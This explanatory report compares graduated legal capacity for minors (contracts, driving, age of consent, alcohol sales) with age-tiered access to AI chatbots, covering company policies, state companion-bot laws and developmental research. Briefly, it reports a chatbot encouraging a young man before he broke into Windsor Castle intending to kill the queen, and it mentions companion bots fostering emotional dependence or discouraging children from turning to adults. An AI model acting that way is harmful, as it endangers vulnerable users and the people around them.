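# Graduated legal capacity for minors as a model for tiered access to AI

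## How law grants adult powers in steps, and how AI services sort users by age

Graduated legal capacity is the practice of giving young people adult legal powers in steps, by age, type of act or experience, rather than all at once at the age of majority (18 in most jurisdictions). For example, a 15-year-old in Colorado may cancel a phone contract she signed last week, and the phone company must accept the cancellation. She may drive only with a licensed adult beside her. She may date a classmate, because the state's age-of-consent law applies only to much older partners. She may not buy beer until she turns 21.

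Legal capacity is the power to do acts that the law treats as binding or valid, and the law varies it for minors in several ways. Contract rules let a minor make most bargains and also undo them, which lawyers call disaffirmance. The adult on the other side has no matching right. Graduated driver licensing moves a new driver from supervised driving to solo driving with limits, and then to a full licence, based on practice as well as age. Close-in-age rules permit sexual activity below the age of consent, or lessen the penalty for it, when the partners are near in age. In many places the same body of law gives no effect to a young person's consent if the older person is a teacher, a coach or someone else in a position of trust. Sales bans prohibit selling alcohol or tobacco to anyone below a set age. The duty falls mainly on the seller, and there is no exception for unusually mature buyers.

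### Five reasons for an age rule

Anyone defending a rule of this sort has to give a rationale, which is some fact about the minor, the activity or the other party. Five such rationales come up repeatedly.

Poor judgement is the most familiar reason for limiting minors' legal powers. A 15-year-old may understand what a two-year phone contract costs and still sign it because her friends are watching or the phone is already in her hand. Her judgement will mostly improve as she grows up, whatever she does in the meantime.

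Inexperience looks similar, but a careful 30-year-old who has never driven is inexperienced too, so age is only a stand-in for practice. A total ban does little to reduce inexperience because it also prevents people from practicing.

Unequal power comes from the relationship between two people. A coach who picks the team has power over even a player who is sensible for her age, so the natural rule restricts the coach.

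Dangerous goods such as alcohol and nicotine injure and addict adults too, so an age limit on them mostly determines when a person may decide for herself whether to take the risk.

Some activities put people at risk without their agreement, as when a new driver shares the road with a cyclist. Neither the driver's willingness nor her parents' permission can replace the cyclist's consent.

Many rules address more than one of these concerns. A ban on driving at night with friends in the car addresses young drivers' inexperience in the dark, their poor judgement around friends, and the danger to other people on the road. The right to cancel a contract protects a minor from both her own poor judgement and the seller's advantage over her.

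An age rule should carry over to an AI function only if the fact that justifies the rule is also present there. The ban on selling beer to minors, for example, rests on what alcohol does to young drinkers and on what drunk people do to others. If an AI shopping assistant orders beer for a 15-year-old, those reasons still apply in full, and the ban should cover the order. If she asks a chatbot how yeast makes alcohol, for a chemistry assignment, nobody receives any alcohol, and the ban provides no ground for refusing her. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), a set of proposals to European lawmakers, draws roughly the same line. Its minimum policy for under-18s would stop AI systems from helping minors get dangerous or illegal substances, but it does not list explaining fermentation among the things to block.

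Few AI functions are as easy to judge as the sale of beer. Usually the fact that justifies an age rule is present to some degree, and somebody has to measure how much. If a rule rests on three facts and the AI function shares one, there is a case for applying only the part of the rule based on that fact. Even then, the burden of enforcing the rule, or what it takes away from young people, can outweigh a good reason for having it. An AI function that shares none of the facts behind existing rules may still be unsafe, because a chatbot may carry risks that the law of minors has never had to deal with.

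### Entry, functions and conduct

Tiered access means different AI functions, defaults or limits for users of different ages. A tier can restrict entry to a service, as a bar does when it turns away everyone under 21. It can admit young users but withhold a single function such as memory or role-play, much as a provisional licence withholds night driving. Or it can restrict how the system behaves towards them, which is closest to the rules for teachers and coaches. Disaffirmance fits none of these, because it lets a minor cancel a contract already made rather than restricting anything beforehand. The main AI services use all three kinds of restriction, in very different proportions.

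Anthropic restricts access by age at entry, and its *Minimum age requirement access restriction* sets 18 as the minimum age for an account with Claude, its chatbot. New laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with developers, and Anthropic uses that information to keep minors out of the mobile app. This limit applies to the account, not the underlying model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) includes guidelines for products serving minors, so a 15-year-old who cannot open a Claude account may still use Claude through, say, another company's tutoring app.

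OpenAI and Google let teenagers use their chatbots. OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* sets the minimum age for ChatGPT at 13 and requires parental consent until 18. Linking a parent's account is optional, so consent seems to rest largely on the teenager's word. Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps* sets the minimum age for Gemini at 13 (or the local equivalent) for personal and school accounts and 18 for work accounts. Parents can also switch Gemini on for a child under 13 through Family Link, Google's app for supervising children's accounts. Google does not offer this in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and is still extending it elsewhere. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, lists Gemini among the services closed to under-13s, which is right for accounts that children manage themselves but out of date for supervised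 accounts.

The most common minimum age for consumer AI, 13, comes from COPPA, a US children's privacy law nearly thirty years old. Nobody chose it by studying what 13-year-olds do with chatbots, and it has little to do with any of the five rationales. COPPA requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Compliance is awkward, and as EFF explains, many internet companies bar those children instead.

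Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, often built by other users, has made the most drastic cut to a single function. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a shrinking daily limit until then that started at two hours. Because conversation is the service's main attraction, the ban comes close to excluding them altogether. Teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. In place of chat, the company offers them Stories, a guided format for interactive fiction. Local News Matters reported that US users would have to verify their age to use open-ended chat. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, gives the minimum age for an account as 16, and noted before the chat ban took effect that users only had to type in a date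 of birth.

Meta set a similar age limit within Instagram, which admits users from age 13. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* describes tests with several accounts whose stated birthdates put them under 18. All of them showed an error message in place of AI Studio, Meta's platform for user-made chatbot characters, which adult accounts could access. The block followed *Wall Street Journal* investigations into those characters.

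OpenAI lets parents control many functions. According to its *Introducing parental controls*, a parent who links accounts can switch off saved memories, voice mode or image generation and can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. A teenager with no linked parent presumably keeps all these functions. Parents can also turn off the sensitive-content filter, but OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that this changes only that safeguard and does not make the account an adult one. Google's control for younger children is cruder. Oberoi (2026), in *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer*, describes the Family Link switch as all or nothing, with daily time limits apparently in development. Google withholds a few functions from under-13s regardless of what parents want, including the setting that saves their Gemini activity and the spoken "Hey Google"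 command.

Rules on chatbot conduct have grown quickly since late 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added Under-18 Principles to the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. With users aged 13 to 17, ChatGPT should take extra care over self-harm, romantic role-play, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, has stricter rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. If a student seems to want finished homework, it can steer them to a study mode that works through the problem in steps.

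Google's rules are much the same in substance. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write in *An update on our mental health work* that Gemini should not act as a companion to minors, claim human attributes or use language that simulates intimacy. Google adds in *6 takeaways from our “Growing Up in the Digital Age” Summit* that its extra safeguards for under-18s cannot be turned off. Both companies are describing what they intend, a word OpenAI itself uses about its principles, and Google warns parents that its filters are not perfect. Some outside support comes from a critic, the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media. Its *Gemini with Teen Protections* reports that when testers tried to draw Gemini into a companion's role, it reminded one of them that it had no body.

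### How the services tell who is under 18

These tiers work only if the company can place each user in the right one. ChatGPT uses the age on the account, a verified age or a predicted age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the prediction draws on signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the hours at which they use the service and how long the account has existed, and it can move a user into the teen version even if they gave an adult birthdate at sign-up. OpenAI says it applies the teen version when it is unsure. An adult wrongly placed there can send a live selfie or an identity document, depending on the country, to Persona, an outside firm, and OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Google began similar sorting with a small set of US users in mid-2025 (Brooks 2025, *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*). Like OpenAI's system,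 Google's uses a single age threshold of 18.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* defends that line by citing teenagers' differences in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation. This is mostly the rationale of poor judgement, stated in psychological terms. It fits the limits on viral dares fairly well but the ban on romantic language less well, because that ban is partly about what the system might do with a teenager's trust, which falls under the rationale of unequal power.

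If judgement is the reason, a single band from 13 to 17 is too broad, because judgement changes a good deal over those years. Common Sense Media criticises Gemini's teen version for treating younger and older teenagers the same. The American Psychological Association, in a statement that OpenAI published alongside its own principles, encouraged developers to be more protective of younger users. The change at 18 is also abrupt. Once ChatGPT identifies an account holder as 18, the teen protections and the link to a parent's account can end, although certain protections can be restored on request, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. The Colorado teenager, by contrast, gains her legal powers at several birthdays between 15 and 21, and has to practise before she gains one of them.

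### What the state companion chatbot laws have in common

The companies devised most of these tiers themselves, and US states have begun to make parts of them legal duties. The state laws usually cover companion chatbots, which give human-like replies and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of the twelve states that had passed them by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Five of the twelve states define companion chatbots broadly enough to include any bot that simulates human conversation, but every state except Hawaii exempts bots with business or other narrow purposes.

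All twelve laws impose two duties regardless of the user's age. Providers must disclose that the user is talking to an AI system and have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. All the laws except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties towards minors. The details vary, but providers must generally take reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content, to avoid rewards and other features that prolong use, and to prevent emotional manipulation, such as a bot discouraging a child from turning to an adult. They must also give parents tools to manage privacy settings and screen time.

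Most of these rules govern how a provider's product must behave with minors and leave minors largely free to use it. Connecticut is the exception. It forbids a provider to offer minors a companion bot if the provider could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, and Tobey and colleagues note that its list of those interactions is longer than other states'. General-purpose chatbots can do so much that a strict reading could bar minors from many of them altogether, which would in effect make the law a restriction on access.

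The states also differ on how much a provider must do to identify minors. In most, a provider owes the extra duties only to users whom it knows to be under age or has good grounds to think are. Two states, Colorado and Georgia, go further and require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia requires them only where they are proportionate to the risk that a minor will reach features that may produce sexually explicit material. Courts have also started to intervene. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those that involve AI chatbots, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reported.

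There is little evidence that such measures protect anyone. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, reviewed 100 empirical studies from 2019 to 2026 and matched each reported risk with the remedies on offer. For most risks they found only proposals. Researchers had built few of the remedies and evaluated fewer. The search covered venues in human-computer interaction, AI ethics and computer security, so it would have missed any trial in a medical or psychology journal, and the evidence may be somewhat better than the review suggests. The evaluations that do exist often measure whether a component works, not whether young people come to less harm. OpenAI's new under-18 evaluations, which score its models against the company's own teen standards, seem to have the same limitation. The results for components are not strong either. Saha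 and colleagues cite a test of moderation systems on young people's conversations with generative AI in which the best system missed about one risky exchange in three.

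## What changes between childhood and adulthood, and whether it predicts vulnerability to AI

Every age rule is based on the assumption that ability grows with age and that a person's age is a fair guide to it. That assumption is safe enough for comparing a 6-year-old with a 26-year-old, but less safe for teenagers, because abilities mature at different times. A 16-year-old can match an adult at one task and lag well behind at another.

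Psychologists distinguish "cold" cognition, which is deliberate reasoning without strong emotion, time pressure or social pressure, from "hot" cognition, which is judgement under any of those conditions. The 15-year-old with the phone contract lacks psychosocial maturity, which means self-control, resistance to social pressure and regard for consequences in emotional or social situations.

### When each kind of judgement matures

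Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, measured cognitive capacity and psychosocial maturity in city-dwellers from 11 countries: China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. The abstract gives a sample of 5,227 people aged 10 to 30. Each person completed a two-hour session of computerised tests and questionnaires in the main local language.

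The score for cognitive capacity combined three tests, in which participants repeated strings of digits in reverse order, did a working-memory task, and produced as many words as they could in a minute. The score for psychosocial maturity combined four measures: a questionnaire about resisting friends' influence, a task that involved choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, a gambling game in which players had to learn to avoid the losing decks of cards, and a puzzle scored by how long a person paused before making the first move.

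Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity climbed steeply from age 10 and levelled off at about 16, while psychosocial maturity rose more steadily and reached adult levels only after 18. They call the interval between the two a "maturity gap".

Cognitive capacity followed much the same curve with age in every country except Jordan. Psychosocial maturity varied far more between countries. It rose in a straight line with age in seven of them. In the United States it rose through the teens and flattened in the twenties, and in Colombia it peaked in the mid-twenties and then declined. In Jordan and Kenya it had no significant relation to age. There is therefore decent support for 16 as the age at which calm reasoning matures, at least on these tests, but no equally general age for psychosocial maturity. Where maturity rises in a straight line, lawmakers also have difficulty choosing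 a threshold, because the rate of development doesn't change at any particular age.

The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up, so some of the differences could reflect generation rather than age. The tests pick up impatience and impulsiveness, which presumably matter a great deal in heated moments, but staff tested each participant individually, and none were angry, in love or surrounded by friends at the time.

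Icenogle and colleagues recommend two legal age boundaries. The first, perhaps at 16, would apply to decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion. The second, at 18 or later, would apply to situations in which psychosocial immaturity may distort judgement. They add that developmental science should inform legal age boundaries but not determine them.

### Abortion, the death penalty and maturity for a purpose

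The idea of separate boundaries owes much to a dispute over two positions that the American Psychological Association took before the US Supreme Court. In *Hodgson v. Minnesota*, a 1990 abortion case, the association argued that adolescents could competently decide whether to have an abortion. In *Roper v. Simmons*, the 2005 case that ended the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, it argued that adolescents' immaturity made them less blameworthy. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Roper*, accused the association of contradicting itself.

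Steinberg, Cauffman and colleagues argued in 2009 that the same 16-year-old can be mature enough to decide about an abortion and too immature to bear full blame for killing someone. Both can be true if calm reasoning matures years before self-control. A girl considering an abortion usually has days to think and can talk to a doctor or another adult, while a teenager who kills someone may act within seconds, angry or egged on by friends.

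Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009), in *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy*, objected that the gap was a product of the tests. An easy test makes an ability seem to stop growing early, because most people soon score near the top, and a hard one can make growth seem to start late. They argued that with different tests, reasoning would appear to develop well into adulthood and psychosocial abilities would appear to stop developing at 16. They also thought the tasks were too unlike what adolescents do in real life.

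Steinberg and colleagues replied that they had chosen measures to match the capacities at issue in the two court cases, and that the critics' alternatives did not match them. That is a good answer for those cases, but it implies that the timing depends on what one measures. The 11-country study does not settle the matter, because it reused some of the same tasks, including a digit test that stops at eight digits and so cannot measure improvement beyond that. The safest reading is that by 16 most people have the basic mental abilities for an unhurried decision, but it would be a stretch to conclude that they reason like adults about, say, conflicting medical statistics.

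*AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, a 2025 essay by J. B. Branch in Issues in Science and Technology, cites *Roper* and research on brain development into the mid-twenties to support banning certain emotionally immersive AI companions for minors. The analogy to *Roper* is loose, because the case was about how much to blame a young person for a terrible act, and a person can be less blameworthy without needing to be kept away from a product. The brain research, taken at face value, would support a ban up to age 25 as much as one up to 18. The essay's own examples of harm also include a 21-year-old man whom a chatbot encouraged before he broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen. The case for a ban therefore has to rest on what companions do to minors in particular.

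### What different uses of AI ask of a teenager

Even homework help, which looks like the clearest case of cold cognition, also takes self-control. A 16-year-old has roughly the memory and reasoning she needs to follow an explanation of quadratic equations, but she also has to decide whether to do the problem or just take the answer. Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026), in *Open Problem*, describe a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in which students simply asked the AI for answers in 56% of opening exchanges. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, then scored 17% lower than them in an exam where nobody could use AI. A third group had a version that gave hints instead of full solutions, and their exam scores did not differ significantly from those of students without AI. The trial included only high-school students,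 so it cannot show whether adults would have resisted the shortcut any better.

A teenager may ask a health question calmly or in distress. A 16-year-old who wants to know whether two medicines interact can read the reply slowly, ask a follow-up and check it with a pharmacist. If she is typing at midnight, frightened that she is pregnant, she is still asking about health but is no longer reasoning calmly. Restricting health topics by age would needlessly block the first conversation, but leaving them open would not account for her distress in the second.

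A late-night conversation in distress depends almost entirely on hot cognition. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of research and expert consultation, reports that adolescents can reason well in neutral settings but take more risks when social feedback, emotion or an immediate reward is in play. Much of that research concerns the influence of other teenagers, whose presence in a car, for example, raises a young driver's risk of crashing. Whether a chatbot has a similar effect is an open question, but in a UK survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, 35% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with a bot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions.

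Romantic role-play with an AI is even less like signing a phone contract at the kitchen table. Its appeal is emotional, and the working memory that digit-span tests measure offers little protection against it. Psychosocial immaturity is therefore a plausible reason for an age limit on such role-play, though unequal power is another.

Uses are hard to sort this way because a single conversation can pass through several of them. A student may start by asking a chatbot for help with maths and end up explaining why she is failing it. Neugnot-Cerioli points out that a general-purpose chatbot can become a companion in private, so she focuses more on how the system behaves than on what kind of product it is. An age tier attached to a product, or even to a named feature, will only roughly match the kind of judgement the user needs at a given moment.

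### How minors respond to chatbots

All of this is inference from research on other subjects. The most direct evidence comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), an online experiment with 284 American parent-child pairs in which the children were aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. The "relational" chatbot talked like a friend, saying that it cared, was proud of the student and would always be there to listen. The "transparent" one was kind but mentioned that AI has no feelings, and talked about what students in general find helpful. Both gave much the same advice, to raise the matter with the group.

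Among those who stated a preference, 67% of the adolescents and 53% of the parents chose the relational chatbot, while 14% of the adolescents and 29% of the parents chose the transparent one. The rest liked both equally. The adolescents felt closer to the relational chatbot than to the transparent one (3.6 against 2.8 on a five-point scale) and trusted it a little more, but did not find it significantly more helpful.

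The 14-point gap may not show that minors are easier to charm than adults, because the paper describes the parents as choosing a chatbot for their child in one passage and for themselves in another. If they were choosing for their child, the gap may reflect parental caution more than adult tastes. More than half of the parents still preferred the friendly version. Participants also read transcripts and never talked to either chatbot, so the experiment measured first impressions, which may or may not lead to attachment.

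Kim and colleagues' comparisons among the adolescents are more informative. Those who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. They also reported more anxiety, scoring 51 against 45 on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. Age mattered much less. Trust in the relational chatbot fell slightly with age (correlation −0.15), and age had no clear link to how human the chatbot seemed. But the adolescents' ages spanned only five years, which makes such a link harder to detect. The study also cannot show whether anxious children are drawn to relational chatbots or using them makes children more anxious.

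There is less research on how understanding changes over childhood. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), 23 young children rated a chatbot and a parent on their ability to perceive, feel, imagine and know things. The chatbot scored below the parent on all four, but above 4 out of 5 for perceiving and knowing. Only two of the children had used a chatbot before, and crediting one with knowledge is hardly unique to children. The study had no older comparison group, so it cannot show when such beliefs fade.

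Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) simulated children to get around the shortage of data in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*. They set up language models to talk like users in four age bands from 6 to 17, then had them converse with four leading models of the time. All four of the tested models scored at least 0.94 out of 1 for educational value but only 0.58 to 0.70 for respecting boundaries, which includes keeping an appropriate emotional distance. Average safety scores were lowest with the simulated 6-to-8-year-olds. Companies have since replaced the tested models. Murali and colleagues also do not claim that their simulated users behave like real children. Checking whether they do would require large collections of conversations between children and AI, which they say do not exist.

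Young adults can be warier of AI than older adults. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) showed 1,485 Americans aged 18 to 77 a simulated chatbot that answered questions about cooking, travel, careers and health. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found it the least human-like, trusted it least and rated its answers as less accurate. Growing up with digital technology may make people warier, and if so, today's 15-year-olds could be warier too. But the study included no minors, and its chatbot supplied information, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to a bot that offers affection.

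Adolescents seem more willing than their parents to ask AI how to behave. *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* found that 22% of adolescents and 12% of parents sought such advice at least occasionally. This shows that adolescents are more exposed to AI advice, but not that a given conversation is more likely to harm them.

Hallitschke and colleagues bring together surveys from 2026 that show how common the exposure is. EU Kids Online found that 72% of more than 25,000 Europeans aged 9 to 16 had used generative AI in the previous month. In the UK, the regulator Ofcom reported that 46% of 8-to-17-year-olds who read AI search summaries believed the summaries were always accurate, and that 11% of AI users that age had used AI as a companion. In the United States, a Common Sense Media survey found that 37% of children confide in AI. A quarter of those who had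 discussed feelings and personal problems with it felt that it understood them better than most people do.

Such figures depend heavily on the question asked. An American survey of 13-to-17-year-olds, cited in *AI Is Turning Too Human* (Zhu, 2026), found that only 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice. None of these figures comes with a matching one for adults, and it would be useful to have some, such as the share of 40-year-olds who think AI summaries are always right.

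Zhu's own study analysed 11,083 posts about AI on r/teenagers, a Reddit forum. One poster, who had repeatedly gone to ChatGPT and Gemini for emotional support, described feeling praised and appreciated, then concluded that "it's just artificial connection" and that it was like talking to a mirror. The posters were self-selected, and a language model sorted their posts into themes, so the study cannot show how typical this is. But it does illustrate that a teenager can feel appreciated by a chatbot while understanding that the connection is artificial. This teenager already knew what state companion chatbot laws require chatbots to disclose. Such a notice helps a child who is confused about what a chatbot is, but probably does much less for one who understands and is lonely.

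The transparent style in Kim and colleagues' experiment changed the chatbot's whole tone rather than just adding a notice. Adolescents liked the transparent chatbot less and felt less close to it. Hallitschke and colleagues suspect that such differences in appeal push children towards unrestricted services.

No known experiment has compared how far the same AI system can persuade minors and adults. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) recruited 3,160 people and measured how far a chatbot shifted opinion on one policy, but it does not establish whether a 15-year-old would have shifted further. The maturity gap suggests that 16-year-olds would resist a weak factual argument about as well as adults do, but give way more often when a chatbot flatters them, hurries them or appeals to their wish to belong. Until somebody tests this, the claim that AI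 persuades minors more easily is a reasonable guess.

Minors could also have more to lose than adults, even if they are no easier to sway. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that adolescents learn to get on with people partly through friction, such as disagreement, embarrassment and rejection, and that a chatbot which is always available and usually agrees offers little of it. This concern is closer to inexperience as a rationale than to poor judgement. It is more a reason to worry about how much human company a chatbot replaces than about one good conversation with it. She acknowledges that research on the effects of these systems lags behind their adoption, so her argument rests mainly on developmental theory and what experts told her.

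### Differences among people of the same age

Children of the same age can differ considerably in maturity. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* reports on 141 children whom researchers assessed three times between the ages of 11 and 18. Using measures of impulse control, risky decisions and emotional processing, the researchers could estimate a child's age to within about ten months either way. The correlation between estimated and actual age was 0.71, which means that age accounted for roughly half of the variation in the estimates. Boys in advanced puberty had weaker impulse control and took more risks than other boys of the same age.

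*Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* measured bone development with ultrasound and found that physically more mature adolescents had better working memory and faster processing than others of the same calendar age. Verbal ability was related to calendar age instead. A tall, early-developing boy of 14 might therefore have the memory of an older teenager but the self-control of a younger one. An AI service that relied on a selfie could easily overestimate both his age and his judgement.

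Critics of age rules can also argue that variation within an age group may exceed the average difference between groups. Whether it does depends on the ability and on how far apart the groups are. Few 11-year-olds will outscore the average 18-year-old on working memory, but the average gap in self-control between 17 and 19 is probably small compared with the differences among 17-year-olds. Age may not be the best predictor of attachment to chatbots. In Kim and colleagues' sample, anxiety and family relationships predicted an adolescent's preference better than age did.

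The usual defense of fixed age limits is that the law needs proxies it can apply. Steinberg and colleagues told their critics that the only logical alternative, presumably an assessment of each person's maturity, was impractical in a legal setting. Age is easy to check, hard to dispute and measured the same way for everyone. A maturity test would lack these advantages and would have to differ for each purpose. A shopkeeper selling beer could not run one in the half minute spent with each customer.

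A chatbot provider is better placed than the shopkeeper to assess individuals, because its system processes every message and can respond when a user of any age sounds desperate. This weakens the reply for risks that show up in conversation, since the provider can act on the distress itself instead of using age as a proxy. But to grant or withhold functions according to each user's loneliness or self-control, a company would have to keep a running psychological profile of every teenager on its service, and many parents would consider that worse than a crude age limit.

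## Contract incapacity and the power to undo a bargain

Contract law has long used a crude age limit, which it softens by letting minors cancel their contracts. In almost every US state, a minor can cancel regardless of how mature she is or how fair the terms were. *CyberInfants* (Preston, 2012) traces this rule, known as the infancy doctrine, to the fifteenth century or earlier. Courts justify it by both the unequal power between the parties and minors' poor judgement.

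*Gaming the System* (Chang and Alemi, 2012) gives a less flattering history of the age of majority. In tenth-century England it was 15. It rose to 21 as armour grew heavier and armies needed stronger men. A medieval lord could also keep the profits from a dead tenant's land until the heir came of age, so he benefited when heirs could not make contracts. American states lowered the age to 18 only in the 1970s, to match the new voting age. None of these ages was based on measurements of young people's judgement, so 18 has no special standing as the age at which people become competent buyers.

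### How a minor cancels a contract

A minor's contract is voidable rather than void, so it works normally until she cancels it. The 15-year-old with the phone contract can use the phone, and the company must provide the service as long as she pays. She can cancel at any time before she turns 18 and for a reasonable time afterwards. There is no set procedure for cancelling, and Sargent (2013) points out in *Misplaced Misrepresentations* that she can even wait until the company sues her for the money. She loses the right to cancel if she ratifies the contract as an adult, either by saying so or, in many cases, by continuing to use and pay for the service.

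The main exception to a minor's power to cancel a contract covers necessaries, such as food, clothing and medical care. It applies only if her parents cannot or will not provide them, and she then owes their reasonable value, which may be less than the agreed price. Preston and Crowther (2012), in *Minor Restrictions*, describe the exception as a mercy to minors who have to fend for themselves, since few sellers would deal with them if they could always cancel. A companion chatbot would hardly qualify as a necessary. A teenager with no other source of medical advice might have an argument that a health chatbot does, but not if her parents would take her to a doctor.

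Courts disagree most about what a minor must give back. Under the majority rule, she returns whatever she still has, in whatever condition, and gets all her money back. Preston cites a Wisconsin case in which a minor returned a damaged car and owed nothing for the damage. In a Nebraska case, a landlord had to refund young tenants' rent and deposit in full, although they had lived in the apartment. The Nebraska case is the closer precedent for a chatbot, because a user can't return months of conversation, just as the tenants couldn't return months of shelter. About a dozen states let the seller deduct depreciation from the refund, and some courts also deduct for the minor's use.

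The 2011 *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, an influential summary of American law that binds no court, adopted a harsher rule. A minor who cancels must pay for the benefits she received if the adult acted in good faith and on reasonable terms. Preston and Crowther cite another contract scholar, Joseph Perillo, who found little or no support for this rule outside New Hampshire. They also object that it would make minors litigate over good faith and fair prices, when the old rule let them simply demand their money back. The *Restatement* does allow courts to decline to order payment where it would defeat the purpose of protecting minors, so much would depend on the judge.

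At common law, a minor who lied about her age could still cancel a contract, though in some states the adult could sue for fraud. Sargent lists five states, Iowa, Kansas, Michigan, Utah and Washington, with statutes under which a minor who claimed to be an adult can lose the right to cancel if the other party had good reason to believe her. Online, that claim is often a sentence buried in the terms of service, so a child can make it without noticing. Preston doubts that such a sentence would be enough, because an adult who relies on this defence must first have made a reasonable effort to check the minor's age.

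Age prediction could weaken or strengthen this defence. A company whose system has flagged a user as probably under 18 can hardly argue that it had good reason to think she was an adult. But if the system wrongly classed her as an adult, that result would be better evidence of the company's good faith than a typed birthdate.

### Finer grades in Germany and Scotland

American contract law treats a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old alike, but Germany's Civil Code gives minors limited capacity to make contracts from age 7. Younger children cannot make contracts. From 7 to 17, a minor can accept a purely beneficial deal, such as a gift, but needs a parent's approval for any other. If the minor signs without approval, the contract takes effect only if a parent later approves it.

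German minors can also buy things with their pocket money. Under section 110 of the Code, a purchase is valid without further approval once the minor has paid in full with money that her parents gave her for that purpose or to spend as she likes. A 10-year-old can therefore buy a comic, and the shop can rely on the sale. A two-year phone contract falls outside the rule because she would be committing pocket money that she does not have yet. The rule limits her possible loss to money she already has and lets her practise making small decisions. A free chatbot account would fall outside the purely beneficial category if its terms of service imposed duties on the user, even though it may look like a gift.

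Scotland changed its rules with the Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991. A person under 16 generally has no capacity, but she can make transactions common for people of her age and circumstances, on terms that are not unreasonable. At 16 she gains full capacity, but until she turns 21 she can ask a court to set aside a transaction she made at 16 or 17 if it has caused her substantial prejudice, or is likely to, and a reasonably prudent adult in her position would not have made it. She loses this right if she induced the deal by lying about her age, or if she ratified it after 18 knowing that she could have challenged it.

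The Scottish line at 16 happens to match the age at which cognitive capacity levelled off in the 11-country study by Icenogle and colleagues. The safety net then deals with the remaining immaturity by letting a court review the bargain instead of testing the person. This is sensible for a 17-year-old who guarantees a relative's business loan, but nearly useless for small online purchases, since few people would go to court over a few months' subscription. Under the test for under-16s, as more 15-year-olds subscribe to companion chatbots, these subscriptions become more "common" for that age and so more likely to be valid, whatever effect they have.

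### Cancelling a companion after eight months

Suppose a 15-year-old pays $20 a month of her own money for a companion chatbot and cancels after eight months, having paid $160. Her refund depends heavily on where she lives.

| Rule | Likely refund | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority American rule | $160 | She has nothing left to return. |
| Deduction for use | $0 if a month's use was worth $20, or $64 if a court values it at $12 | The company keeps the value of what she used. |
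| Restatement (Third) | $0 if the price was reasonable and the company acted in good faith, otherwise up to $160 | She must pay for benefits received from a fair dealer. |
| Misrepresentation-of-age statute | $0 if she claimed to be an adult and the company had good reason to believe it | She has lost the right to cancel. |
| Germany | Probably $0 for months paid from pocket money, or up to $160 if the money was not hers to spend freely and her parents refuse approval | Pocket-money purchases are valid once she has paid. |
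| Scotland | $0 if the subscription is ordinary for her age and the terms are reasonable, otherwise up to $160 | Only ordinary transactions bind a person under 16. |

Details could change several of these figures. A state that deducts only for depreciation might still order a full refund, because a used-up service leaves nothing to depreciate. Michigan's misrepresentation statute, as Sargent describes it, covers goods and loans, so it may not apply to a chatbot subscription. If the girl used her father's card with his permission, the company could argue that the contract was his and that she has nothing to cancel.

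Under every rule, the minor can recover only money. Over eight months she may have told the chatbot about fights with her mother and a crush on a classmate, and the company may still have the transcripts. She may have got into the habit of opening the app whenever she can't sleep. She may also have benefited from the companionship, and a court that deducted the value of her use from the refund would be charging her for that benefit.

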